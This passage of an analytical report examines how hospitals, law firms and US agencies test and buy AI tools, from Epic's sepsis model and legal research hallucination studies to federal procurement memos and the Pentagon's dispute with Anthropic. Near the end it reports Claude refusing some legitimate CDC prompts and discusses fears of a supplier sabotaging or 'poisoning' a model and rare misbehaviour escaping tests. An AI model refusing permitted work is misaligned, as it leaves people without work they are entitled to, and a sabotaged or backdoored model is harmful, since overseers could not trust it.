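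Epic released a second version in August 2022. It had started work on the new version in February 2021, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). That was four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study can't have prompted the project, though it may have influenced the result. Epic adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, which STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* calls a major shift.

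The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had first trained it on their own data. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version, which ran silently on the same patients. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version, so this time the results supported its claim. The finding is more credible because Andrew Wong and Singh, who both worked on the critical 2021 study, also worked on this one.

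Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of cases. Their results, converted to 100 encounters, look like this beside the old Michigan figures:

| Per 100 encounters | Discrimination | Sepsis cases | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, first version | 0.63 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 16 |
| Michigan, second version | 0.82 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 16 |
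| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 11 |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 6 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 4 |

At Michigan, the second version raised about as many false alarms as the first but missed far fewer cases. The two rows aren't strictly comparable, because the studies defined sepsis differently. The new version can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. When they are included, the model caught about 42% of cases there, although doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of the patients who arrived with it.

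Better discrimination doesn't guarantee that a larger share of alerts will be right. MetroHealth had the best discrimination of the four, but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. A hospital that compared tools by discrimination alone could underestimate how many false alarms its staff would have to handle.

The score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases also varied, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives.

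Hospitals again adopted the model before outsiders had tested it widely. The second version was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, but the first independent test at several health systems appeared only in February 2026. Wong and colleagues had to get Epic's own accuracy figures from two of its employees in a video meeting. Hospitals turned out to be right to trust Epic about the second version, though they had trusted it just as much about the first.

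Epic told the researchers that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model three years after the better one came out, compared with 95 using the new one. Switching takes more work than staying, because Epic recommends training the new version locally. People who stay with their first chatbot behave similarly, but these organisations have professional buyers and, at least since February, published evidence that the newer version is better.

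### How many hospitals test their models

Michigan could run its test because it had researchers who knew how. A study by Nong and colleagues, published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, used a 2023 American Hospital Association survey to examine how common local testing is. About 65% of the hospitals surveyed, or 1,696, used predictive models within their records systems, according to MedTech Dive. Of these, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether they work worse for some groups of patients. About 660 hospitals therefore used predictive models without reporting a local test of accuracy.

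The 61% figure probably overstates how thoroughly hospitals evaluate their models. Later figures from ASTP (2025), the government's health technology office, show that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most of these hospitals evaluated some of their models, but fewer evaluated most or all. A hospital could therefore have tested its readmission model thoroughly without evaluating its sepsis model.

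Healthcare Dive reports that testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* notes that it was less common where the records vendor supplied the model. If hospitals have more reason to check someone else's model than their own, the opposite pattern would make more sense. Hospitals may treat the vendor's name as a substitute for a test. It may also be that hospitals able to build a model already employ people who can test one. The survey data don't show which matters more.

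Nong and colleagues suggest several reasons why hospitals don't test models, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial reward, underestimating the possible harm and a belief that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Even a fairly small hospital can have enough patients to test at least a model's accuracy. Suppose it admits 2,000 patients a year and 80 of them develop sepsis. If it measured a discrimination of 0.63, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.07 either way, which would rule out the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. So such a hospital could have found the same problem as Michigan from one year of records, if it had someone who could do the analysis.

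Bias is harder to detect in a small hospital. If a minority group accounts for 250 of the patients in the hospital's test of the model and 10 of the sepsis cases, the margin of error for that group is about 0.19, so the model could be nearly useless for them and the test might not show it. Small hospitals would have to pool their results to find out. Rural hospitals were also less likely to use predictive models, so fewer of them are exposed to bad models or benefit from good ones.

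### Note-writing tools and other language models

Hospitals are now adopting language models, for instance to draft clinical notes, and these also often come through the records system. In a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals, 31.5% used generative AI built into their records software and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. Such plans are often delayed, so the second figure may overstate how many hospitals adopt it in that time.

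Researchers have published much less about how hospitals choose between such products. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* analyses the survey behind those figures. The survey asked where hospitals got their *predictive* AI and how much of it they had tested locally, so it can't show why a hospital prefers one note-writing tool to another.

For some hospitals, the practical question may be which of Epic's features to switch on. Diaz (2026) reports in *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* that in September 2026, Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, was holding back 50 of Epic's AI features and planned to introduce them gradually with clinical oversight. This seems a sensible way to handle so many features, although one hospital is little evidence of what others do. The delay also helps only if the hospital uses the time to test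 the features.

A note-writing tool is harder to test than a sepsis model. A hospital can look up which patients developed sepsis, but someone has to compare a note with what the patient said to find out whether it omitted a symptom. Hospitals may be tempted to judge these tools by how much time they save or whether doctors like them, since both are easy to measure. The doctor who signs the note is supposed to catch errors, but automation bias makes that a weak safeguard.

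### A federal label for predictive models

Until the end of 2026, a federal rule gives hospitals some help. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health records software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers whose certified software includes a predictive model have had to provide a set of facts about the model, called source attributes.

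There are 31 of them, by the count in Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule. They cover

- who developed the model and who paid for it
- what it predicts, which patients it is meant for, and uses the developer advises against
- the data used to train and test it, including any use of race, age or social circumstances
- its known risks, how the developer validated it and how well it performed
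- how the developer will monitor and update it.

HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that the software must make this information available to users in plain language, either on the screen or through a link. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the result to a nutrition label.

Such a label might have warned hospitals about the first sepsis model, depending on who read it. The headline figure wouldn't have helped, because Epic already gave hospitals an information sheet with its own accuracy figures, and a label could have repeated them truthfully. But the label would also have had to describe the training data. A specialist who read that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes might have asked the question that Michigan's researchers asked later.

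In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement for source attributes, the labels on these models, along with 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes only 14 of the criteria but still abolishes the source attributes from 28 December. It also ends developers' duty to manage the models' risks. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, ONC's main reasons are that clinicians rarely opened the labels during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule already address the safety of algorithms.

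Most commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some argued that its real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. This is a strong objection. A purchasing committee might read a label once, before signing a contract that affects thousands of patients, so how often doctors open it is a poor measure of its use to the committee. It would help to know how many committees used the labels, but the rule had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop this part of it.

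The savings from changing the labels are also hard to judge, because the $1.55 billion the government expects to save covers all the changes in the new rule. The EHR Association (2026), which represents companies that make records software, welcomed several of the changes but did not single out this one.

The FDA never had to review the original sepsis model, and Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside records software still fall outside its reviews. In May 2026, however, Bayesian Health, a rival of Epic's in this field, announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor, according to Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. A hospital comparing the two products could consider that clearance, but it would still need to know how each performs on the hospital's own patients.

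From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large health system can probably insist on this and has staff who can interpret the facts. A small independent hospital has less bargaining power and is less likely to test the model itself, so it stands to lose the most.

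## Law firms and legal research tools

American lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. Most search for these in Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, or Lexis, owned by LexisNexis. In late 2023 both companies began selling AI tools that answer legal questions in ordinary language. Earlier that year a New York lawyer had faced sanctions for citing nonexistent cases generated by ChatGPT, so buyers had good reason to ask whether the new tools would produce fake cases too.

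### What the companies promised

LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" when it launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023. A hallucination is false information that an AI model makes up. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, quote similar claims from its competitors. A Thomson Reuters executive said the company avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Casetext, a start-up that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, said its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". None of the companies had published evidence for these claims.

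The claims were based on a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that seem relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those documents. This should make invented cases much rarer, because the model no longer has to recall case names from its training.

These tools can still give wrong answers if the search finds the wrong document or the model misreads a relevant one. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, probably because the names were similar. The case is real, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in that sense, but a different judge had decided it.

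LexisNexis was promising hallucination-free citations in roughly that narrow sense. "Linked" means that the user can click through to a document. Wellen later wrote in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations* that "our promise is not perfection". Five months before the launch, a LexisNexis executive had said that no generative AI platform was hallucination-free, according to ABA Journal's *LexisNexis announces new generative artificial intelligence platform*. A careful reader could work out what the promise covered, but a partner who saw only the headline would probably have expected more.

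### The Stanford study

Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing the tools, so they couldn't later pick only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, such as questions about overturned cases. Twenty-two contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

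The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted refusals and answers without sources as incomplete, and the last column of the table leaves these out.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
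| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without access to a legal database. So retrieval seems to help, though much less than advertised.

In *Robers v. United States*, a loan fraud case, the Supreme Court decided that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has not yet got back any of the money. In one of its errors, Westlaw's tool gave the opposite holding. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake when it presented a rule on vehicle searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it.

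Magesh and colleagues argue, probably rightly, that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but *Robers* turns up in a search, so she has to read the opinion to discover that the court said the opposite. In some answers, Westlaw's tool stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case at all. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to overruled cases, which would remove a lawyer's best clue that the rule was no longer valid.

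The 16-point gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw is too large to be luck, since the margin of error on 202 questions is about 8 points either way. Marking legal answers involves judgment, and a second marker agreed with the first on only 85% of a sample, so the exact rates are less certain than the ranking.

Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave them more chances to contain a mistake. If every word were equally likely to contain an error, Lexis+ AI's error rate would have risen from 17% to about 26% with answers as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap, but lawyers still have to check every extra sentence.

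These rates are for products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI that April, just as the researchers finished testing the old one, and AI models have improved greatly since. The table is therefore not a sound basis for a firm choosing between the two today.

### The wrong product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of how-to guides and checklists. The study didn't include Westlaw's main AI tool. Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to it, according to Magesh and colleagues.

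Thomson Reuters objected, with some justification, that the researchers had used Practical Law for a job it wasn't built to do. One of the study's example questions wrongly assumed that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalising same-sex marriage. Practical Law accepted the false premise, but Westlaw's tool corrected it when a law firm's knowledge officer asked the same question, according to LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The study also quoted a Westlaw executive's claim that retrieval cuts hallucinations "to nearly zero" without making clear that he was talking about Westlaw's tool, which the researchers hadn't tested. In context, he seems to have meant made-up cases and statutes, a narrower category than the one the researchers measured.

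Still, Thomson Reuters could have avoided the problem by granting access earlier. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* says the company provided access in the days before publication, after seeing an advance copy. The researchers say they got access after releasing their first results. Either way, the access came too late for the first version.

LexisNexis said that the researchers had never contacted it and that its own analysis showed a much lower hallucination rate. It added that they seemed to define the term more broadly, but said it valued their framework. It also used the study in its marketing, advertising in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' tool. The company acknowledged on that page that the comparison was limited, but repeated the "hallucination-free" promise that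 the study had criticised.

The researchers tested Westlaw's tool in late May, and its 33% error rate was the highest of the three. Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests, using the kinds of questions customers actually ask, showed about 90% accuracy. It suggested that the study had included types of questions the company rarely or never sees.

Unusual questions can't explain much of the difference. The 52 questions that contained false premises or asked for simple facts are the most likely to count as unusual. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 67 questions in all. For its error rate on the other 150 to be 10%, it would have had to hallucinate on all 52, but the researchers found that accuracy was highest on false-premise questions. Customers' everyday questions may be easier, or the company's graders may be more lenient. Outsiders can't tell because Thomson Reuters didn't publish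 its questions.

### Who has tested the tools since

The company Vals AI has run two comparisons of legal AI products. In the first, from February 2025, vendors could choose which tasks to enter. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the seven and got the highest average score across those four, while LexisNexis withdrew from everything except legal research, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. Vals AI then moved legal research into a separate study.

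Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put about 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT and to three smaller companies' legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers with experience in legal research answered the same questions without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The overall scores combined accuracy, presentation and the quality of the sources. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

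When they gave an answer, the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. They scored 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing suitable sources. A firm that pays for a specialist tool might therefore be paying mostly for better citations, which are worth buying if its lawyers check them. The three tools' accuracy scores ranged from 78% to 81%, too close to rank them on 200 questions.

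Neither Westlaw's tool nor Lexis+ AI took part in Vals AI's benchmark. Their vendors, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, didn't opt in and gave no reason, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). A year earlier, the new head of Thomson Reuters' legal business said he welcomed open benchmarking (quoted in LawSites' *New President of Thomson Reuters Legal Segment Says Industry Needs Open Benchmarking*). A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the test wasn't designed for enterprise tools.

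Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw before publication, and it might have had no vendors without that rule. But the rule allows selective publication, as did private testing on Arena, where companies could try many models and publish only the best score. If vendors with poor results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will make legal AI look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

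Buyers who want figures for the largest products mostly have to rely on the vendors. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, August 2026) describes how experienced attorneys reviewed CoCounsel's work on 50 complex tasks from Thomson Reuters' own benchmark. The tasks may well be more realistic than exam questions, but Thomson Reuters chose the test and also sells CoCounsel.

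Paxton AI, a smaller vendor, announced more than 94% accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". According to Guha, Zhang and colleagues in *There is no free benchmark*, the task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another. They found it so easy that very simple word-counting programs got nearly perfect scores.

### What stops outsiders from testing

Guha and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Stanford study, explain why independent tests are scarce. Vendors sell most legal AI systems only to institutions, so academics often can't get access. Trained lawyers have to mark the answers by hand, which is expensive. The law also differs from place to place and changes over time, so a test of eviction advice might need new answers for every county and every year. Academic journals reward a new benchmark much more than repeated updates to an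 old one.

Contract terms also make these tools harder to test. LexisNexis's terms prohibited automated access, so Magesh and colleagues had to paste in their questions by hand. Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) also prohibit automated connections without written permission and allow customers to use its services only for their own internal business purposes.

It is less clear whether a customer may publish its own test results. Under the same terms, "performance information" derived from a customer's use belongs to Thomson Reuters, and customers may not publish it. Read broadly, that term could include accuracy scores from a law firm's own tests. Thomson Reuters may not have intended this, and neither its *Product Specific Terms for Legal Products and Services with AI Functionality* (2026) nor its *AI Usage Policy* (2026) mentions publishing test results. A cautious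 firm would probably still ask Thomson Reuters before publishing its results, or not publish them.

As Guha and colleagues point out, a law firm that finds a better tool gains by keeping it secret, because other firms that would benefit from it are probably competing for the same clients. Each firm may then pay for a test that others have already done, while firms that can't afford a test learn nothing from the others' results.

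### How firms choose

By January 2024, at least 41 of the 100 largest American law firms were using some form of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. The evidence on how firms choose a product is mostly anecdotes and press releases, so it can show some firms' reasons but not how common those reasons are.

Some large firms try a product before buying it. Paul Weiss, which has more than $2 billion in annual revenue, evaluated the legal assistant Harvey but published no results and used no quantitative benchmarks. Magesh and colleagues cite a report that the need to check Harvey's answers made any efficiency gains hard to measure.

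Pilots like these can easily end up measuring enthusiasm. After Fisher Phillips became the first major firm to deploy CoCounsel, its chief knowledge officer said its attorneys felt as if they were in a science fiction novel (ABA Journal). Thomson Reuters says customers who tried its Westlaw tool before release were extremely positive "even when they found inaccuracies themselves". Their enthusiasm may have been justified if the tool saved more time than its mistakes wasted, but it is weak evidence about the mistakes they didn't find.

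To distinguish two research tools with error rates of 17% and 33%, by the standard that required 700 graded answers for the translator, a firm would need to ask each tool about 110 questions. At half an hour per answer, marking them would take about 110 hours of a lawyer's time. A firm with hundreds of lawyers could spare the time, but a lawyer working alone would lose nearly three weeks of work. Small firms could share the job. Above the Law's *In 'AI Smackdown,' Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* describes how three law librarians compared the answers of three leading products and presented their findings to a regional association.

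Firms can also look at what their peers have bought. DLA Piper (2023) announced in March 2023 that it would use CoCounsel, and McGuireWoods (2023) did the same in August. Both called it "a first-of-its-kind AI legal assistant" and described its abilities in nearly identical sentences, which suggests that much of the wording came from the vendor. A reader might mistake the announcements for independent opinions of the product. Each firm may have tested CoCounsel thoroughly, but the shared sentences aren't evidence that it did.

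An existing subscription gives a vendor much the same advantage that Epic had with hospitals. Thomson Reuters (2025) attached its generative AI terms to a county attorney's office order form, alongside the terms for its other products. An office that already pays for Westlaw can add an AI tool with little extra paperwork, whereas a new vendor has to persuade it to sign a new contract.

Law firms probably examine security more carefully than accuracy, partly because they can write security into a contract. Lawyers have to keep clients' information confidential, and both CoCounsel announcements stressed that it kept data private. In its 2026 terms, Thomson Reuters promises not to train generative models on customers' questions or documents without a separate agreement. It makes no such promise about accuracy, and a firm's lawyers should notice that the terms differ from the advertising. The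 company's general terms disclaim any warranty that the services will be free of inaccuracies, make the customer solely responsible for checking the output, and generally cap the company's liability at a year's fees.

### Professional duties and sanctions

Lawyers have to check their research whichever tool they buy. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some version, they must be competent and must supervise the help they use. Bar associations in New York and California also tell lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of the technology. Vendors publish little about how often their tools are wrong, which makes this difficult.

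The duty to check also makes the choice of vendor less important. If a tool hallucinates on 17% of questions, a lawyer who asks ten has an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer. At the 10% error rate Thomson Reuters claimed, the chance is still 65%. She has to check all ten answers either way, but a more accurate tool leaves her fewer errors to fix and reduces the harm when she is too rushed to check properly.

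Lawyers still file invented cases, even though sanctions have made the problem notorious. Guha and colleagues cite more than 120 documented instances of fabricated citations and law, and by October 2025 Vals AI had counted over 370 court submissions worldwide with invented citations or faulty legal analysis from AI. The counts use different definitions, and some of the growth must come from more lawyers using AI and more people looking for its mistakes. We can't tell how many such filings there would have been without the sanctions.

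By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI. Guha and colleagues consider disclosure rules crude because the rules treat all AI tools alike. A lawyer who used a carefully designed research tool and one who pasted a question into a free chatbot might file the same notice, so the rule gives neither a reason to choose the better tool.

The publicity probably pushed firms towards tools that link to real cases, and vendors certainly used it. One Thomson Reuters advertisement, quoted by Magesh and colleagues, mentioned the "horror stories" about AI making things up. An opposing lawyer or a judge's clerk can spot a nonexistent case in minutes, but may miss a real case that says the opposite of what the brief claims. Firms that choose a tool mainly to avoid the embarrassment of citing nonexistent cases have less reason to ask how often it misdescribes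 real ones.

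## Government purchasing in the United States

Unlike a small law firm, the US government can set its own terms when it buys AI. The main rules are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo that Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to agencies in April 2025. It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid from 30 September 2025, and to later renewals of older contracts. It doesn't apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system.

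### From a need to a contract

An agency that follows the memo goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff from purchasing, IT, privacy, law and other offices describe what the agency needs and list the risks. They also judge whether the use is "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output would be the main basis for decisions about such things as people's rights, benefits or safety.
2. They research the market and, where practicable, see products demonstrated in conditions close to the agency's own.
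3. The agency publishes its requirements and invites bids.
4. It tests the products on offer as far as practicable and awards a contract.
5. An official authorises the system to operate, which is mainly a decision about information security.
6. The agency monitors the system and eventually decides whether to renew the contract.

Vendors can complete some of the security review before a particular sale. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's Claude received authorisation in June 2025 under FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. These approvals matter to agencies that handle secrets, but they don't show whether a model gives good advice.

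An agency can sometimes use a deal that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other agencies, has already negotiated. In August 2025, the GSA announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

Agreements like this can make price useless as a guide to quality. Suppose two vendors each offer an agency their assistant for $1 for the first year. The price gives the agency no reason to prefer either, and it doesn't show what the assistant will cost later. If the agency has 10,000 employees and the vendor later charges $20 a month for each, the annual bill rises from $1 to $2.4 million. By then the staff will have built their work around the assistant, so switching to another would be expensive too. An official who spends $1 also has less reason to demand test results than one who has to justify spending millions.

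Vought's memo requires contracts to include protections against vendor lock-in, such as the right to move data and models elsewhere. It also suggests that agencies give credit to vendors that publish uniform prices and avoid exclusive discounts.

The rules have a gap for AI that comes inside other software. The memo exempts common commercial products with substantial uses besides AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. The exemption is sensible for spelling correction, but a product's AI features can expand greatly after an agency buys it. Hospitals acquired Epic's sepsis model in much the same way.

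### Testing on the agency's own work

Agencies "must, to the greatest extent practicable, test proposed solutions" when they evaluate bids, but an agency short of staff could decide that very little testing is practicable. The memo also sets no minimum number of test questions and no pass mark.

The rules for testing after the award are more exact. The contract must allow the agency to evaluate the system regularly. For an independent evaluation, the agency must use test data it defined itself. The data should resemble what the system will handle in practice, and the vendor shouldn't have access to it. This keeps the vendor from tuning the model to the test, as companies could with Arena's leaderboard. An agency may let the vendor run the tests instead, but must monitor them closely and get results detailed enough for someone else to check, if practicable.

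A fairly small test can be useful. Suppose an agency wants an assistant to help its staff answer questions about benefits, and one model is right 90% of the time and another 80%. By the standard that required 700 graded answers for the translator, about 200 from each model would be enough to tell them apart. An agency that answers such questions every day already has plenty of questions to use and staff who can grade the answers.

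Agencies could also share what they learn. Contracts may not stop them from disclosing test results internally, and Vought ordered a shared collection of purchasing tools, contract clauses and negotiated prices. Federal agencies usually have more reason to pool such information than competing law firms do. But only the executive branch can see the collection, so a city government or hospital considering the same model can't benefit from it.

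The British government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, published in 2020, take a similar approach. They advise departments to form a team with varied expertise, assess their data before approaching vendors and describe the problem to be solved instead of specifying a product. They also warn against vendor lock-in and black-box algorithms, whose workings the buyer can't examine. The British guidelines are mainly advice, while parts of the American memo are binding, although the words "to the greatest extent practicable" narrow that difference.

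### Documents for "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" models answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideologically neutral" models don't slant their answers towards a partisan view unless the user asks. Vought explained how to apply the order that December, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). When an agency invites bids for a language model, it must ask the vendor for

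- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that violate the two principles.

An agency may also ask for the model's standing instructions, the vendor's own accuracy scores and the results of the vendor's bias tests. One bias test uses pairs of political prompts. For example, a tester could ask for a speech praising a Democrat's record and another praising a Republican's, then check whether the model treats the two requests alike.

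The December memo requires the agency only to collect enough information to judge whether the model complies, not to run any such test itself. A vendor could supply all four items without revealing how well its model does the agency's work, so the April memo's testing requirement matters more for the quality of advice. The reporting system is also limited because users can report only the errors they notice.

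Still, the requirements have some force. Under the memo, agencies should make compliance a condition of payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The Department of Energy has made the memo mandatory purchasing policy throughout the department (DOE, 2026). The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The acceptable use policy, one of the four documents, can show a buyer what the maker thinks its model isn't ready to do. A disagreement over one such policy led to the government's largest fight with an AI supplier.

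### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that it denied to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

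Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. The company said that giving up its limits on these uses would also contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

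On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it didn't agree within three days, and said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

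Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

One of the two laws the Pentagon used to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk defines the term as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments.

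### What makes a supplier trustworthy

Nobody can predict from a language model's weights how it will behave in every situation, so trusting a model partly means trusting its developer. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about what makes a developer trustworthy.

The Pentagon expects a trustworthy supplier to let the government decide how to use a product within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the risk grew when the company insisted on limits beyond those in the law, and grew further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

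Anthropic believed that a supplier should be open about what its product can't safely do, and that the buyer shouldn't have to take the supplier's word for the rest. It gave evidence that after delivering a model, Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The government didn't rebut this evidence. In court it fell back on a different concern, that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version.

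Testing can't fully rule out rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaved on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 prompts would miss the problem about 90% of the time. This limit applies to every company's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other "black box" models, so its case against Anthropic depended on the company's conduct.

Anthropic's open refusal of the Pentagon's terms is weak evidence that it planned to sabotage its model, and may even be evidence against it, because a supplier with such a plan would have had good reason to accept the terms and keep quiet. The refusal is better evidence that the company might withhold a future model or train one to decline certain tasks. A military buyer could reasonably choose another vendor for that reason alone.

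A milder version of the problem had already occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose work involves subjects that an AI company might restrict for the public. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record indicates that the agency suspected malice. Restrictions can obstruct legitimate work even when the supplier means well.

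The government's behaviour makes it hard to believe it seriously feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, for cybersecurity.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Judge Rita Lin decided the California case on 27 August 2026. The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September.

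| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was there a supply-chain risk? | No; the stated reasons were implausible and appeared to be a pretext | The Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that there was |
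| Free speech | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it | No violation |
| Fair process | The government denied Anthropic a proper chance to respond beforehand | No violation |

According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the appeals court's majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

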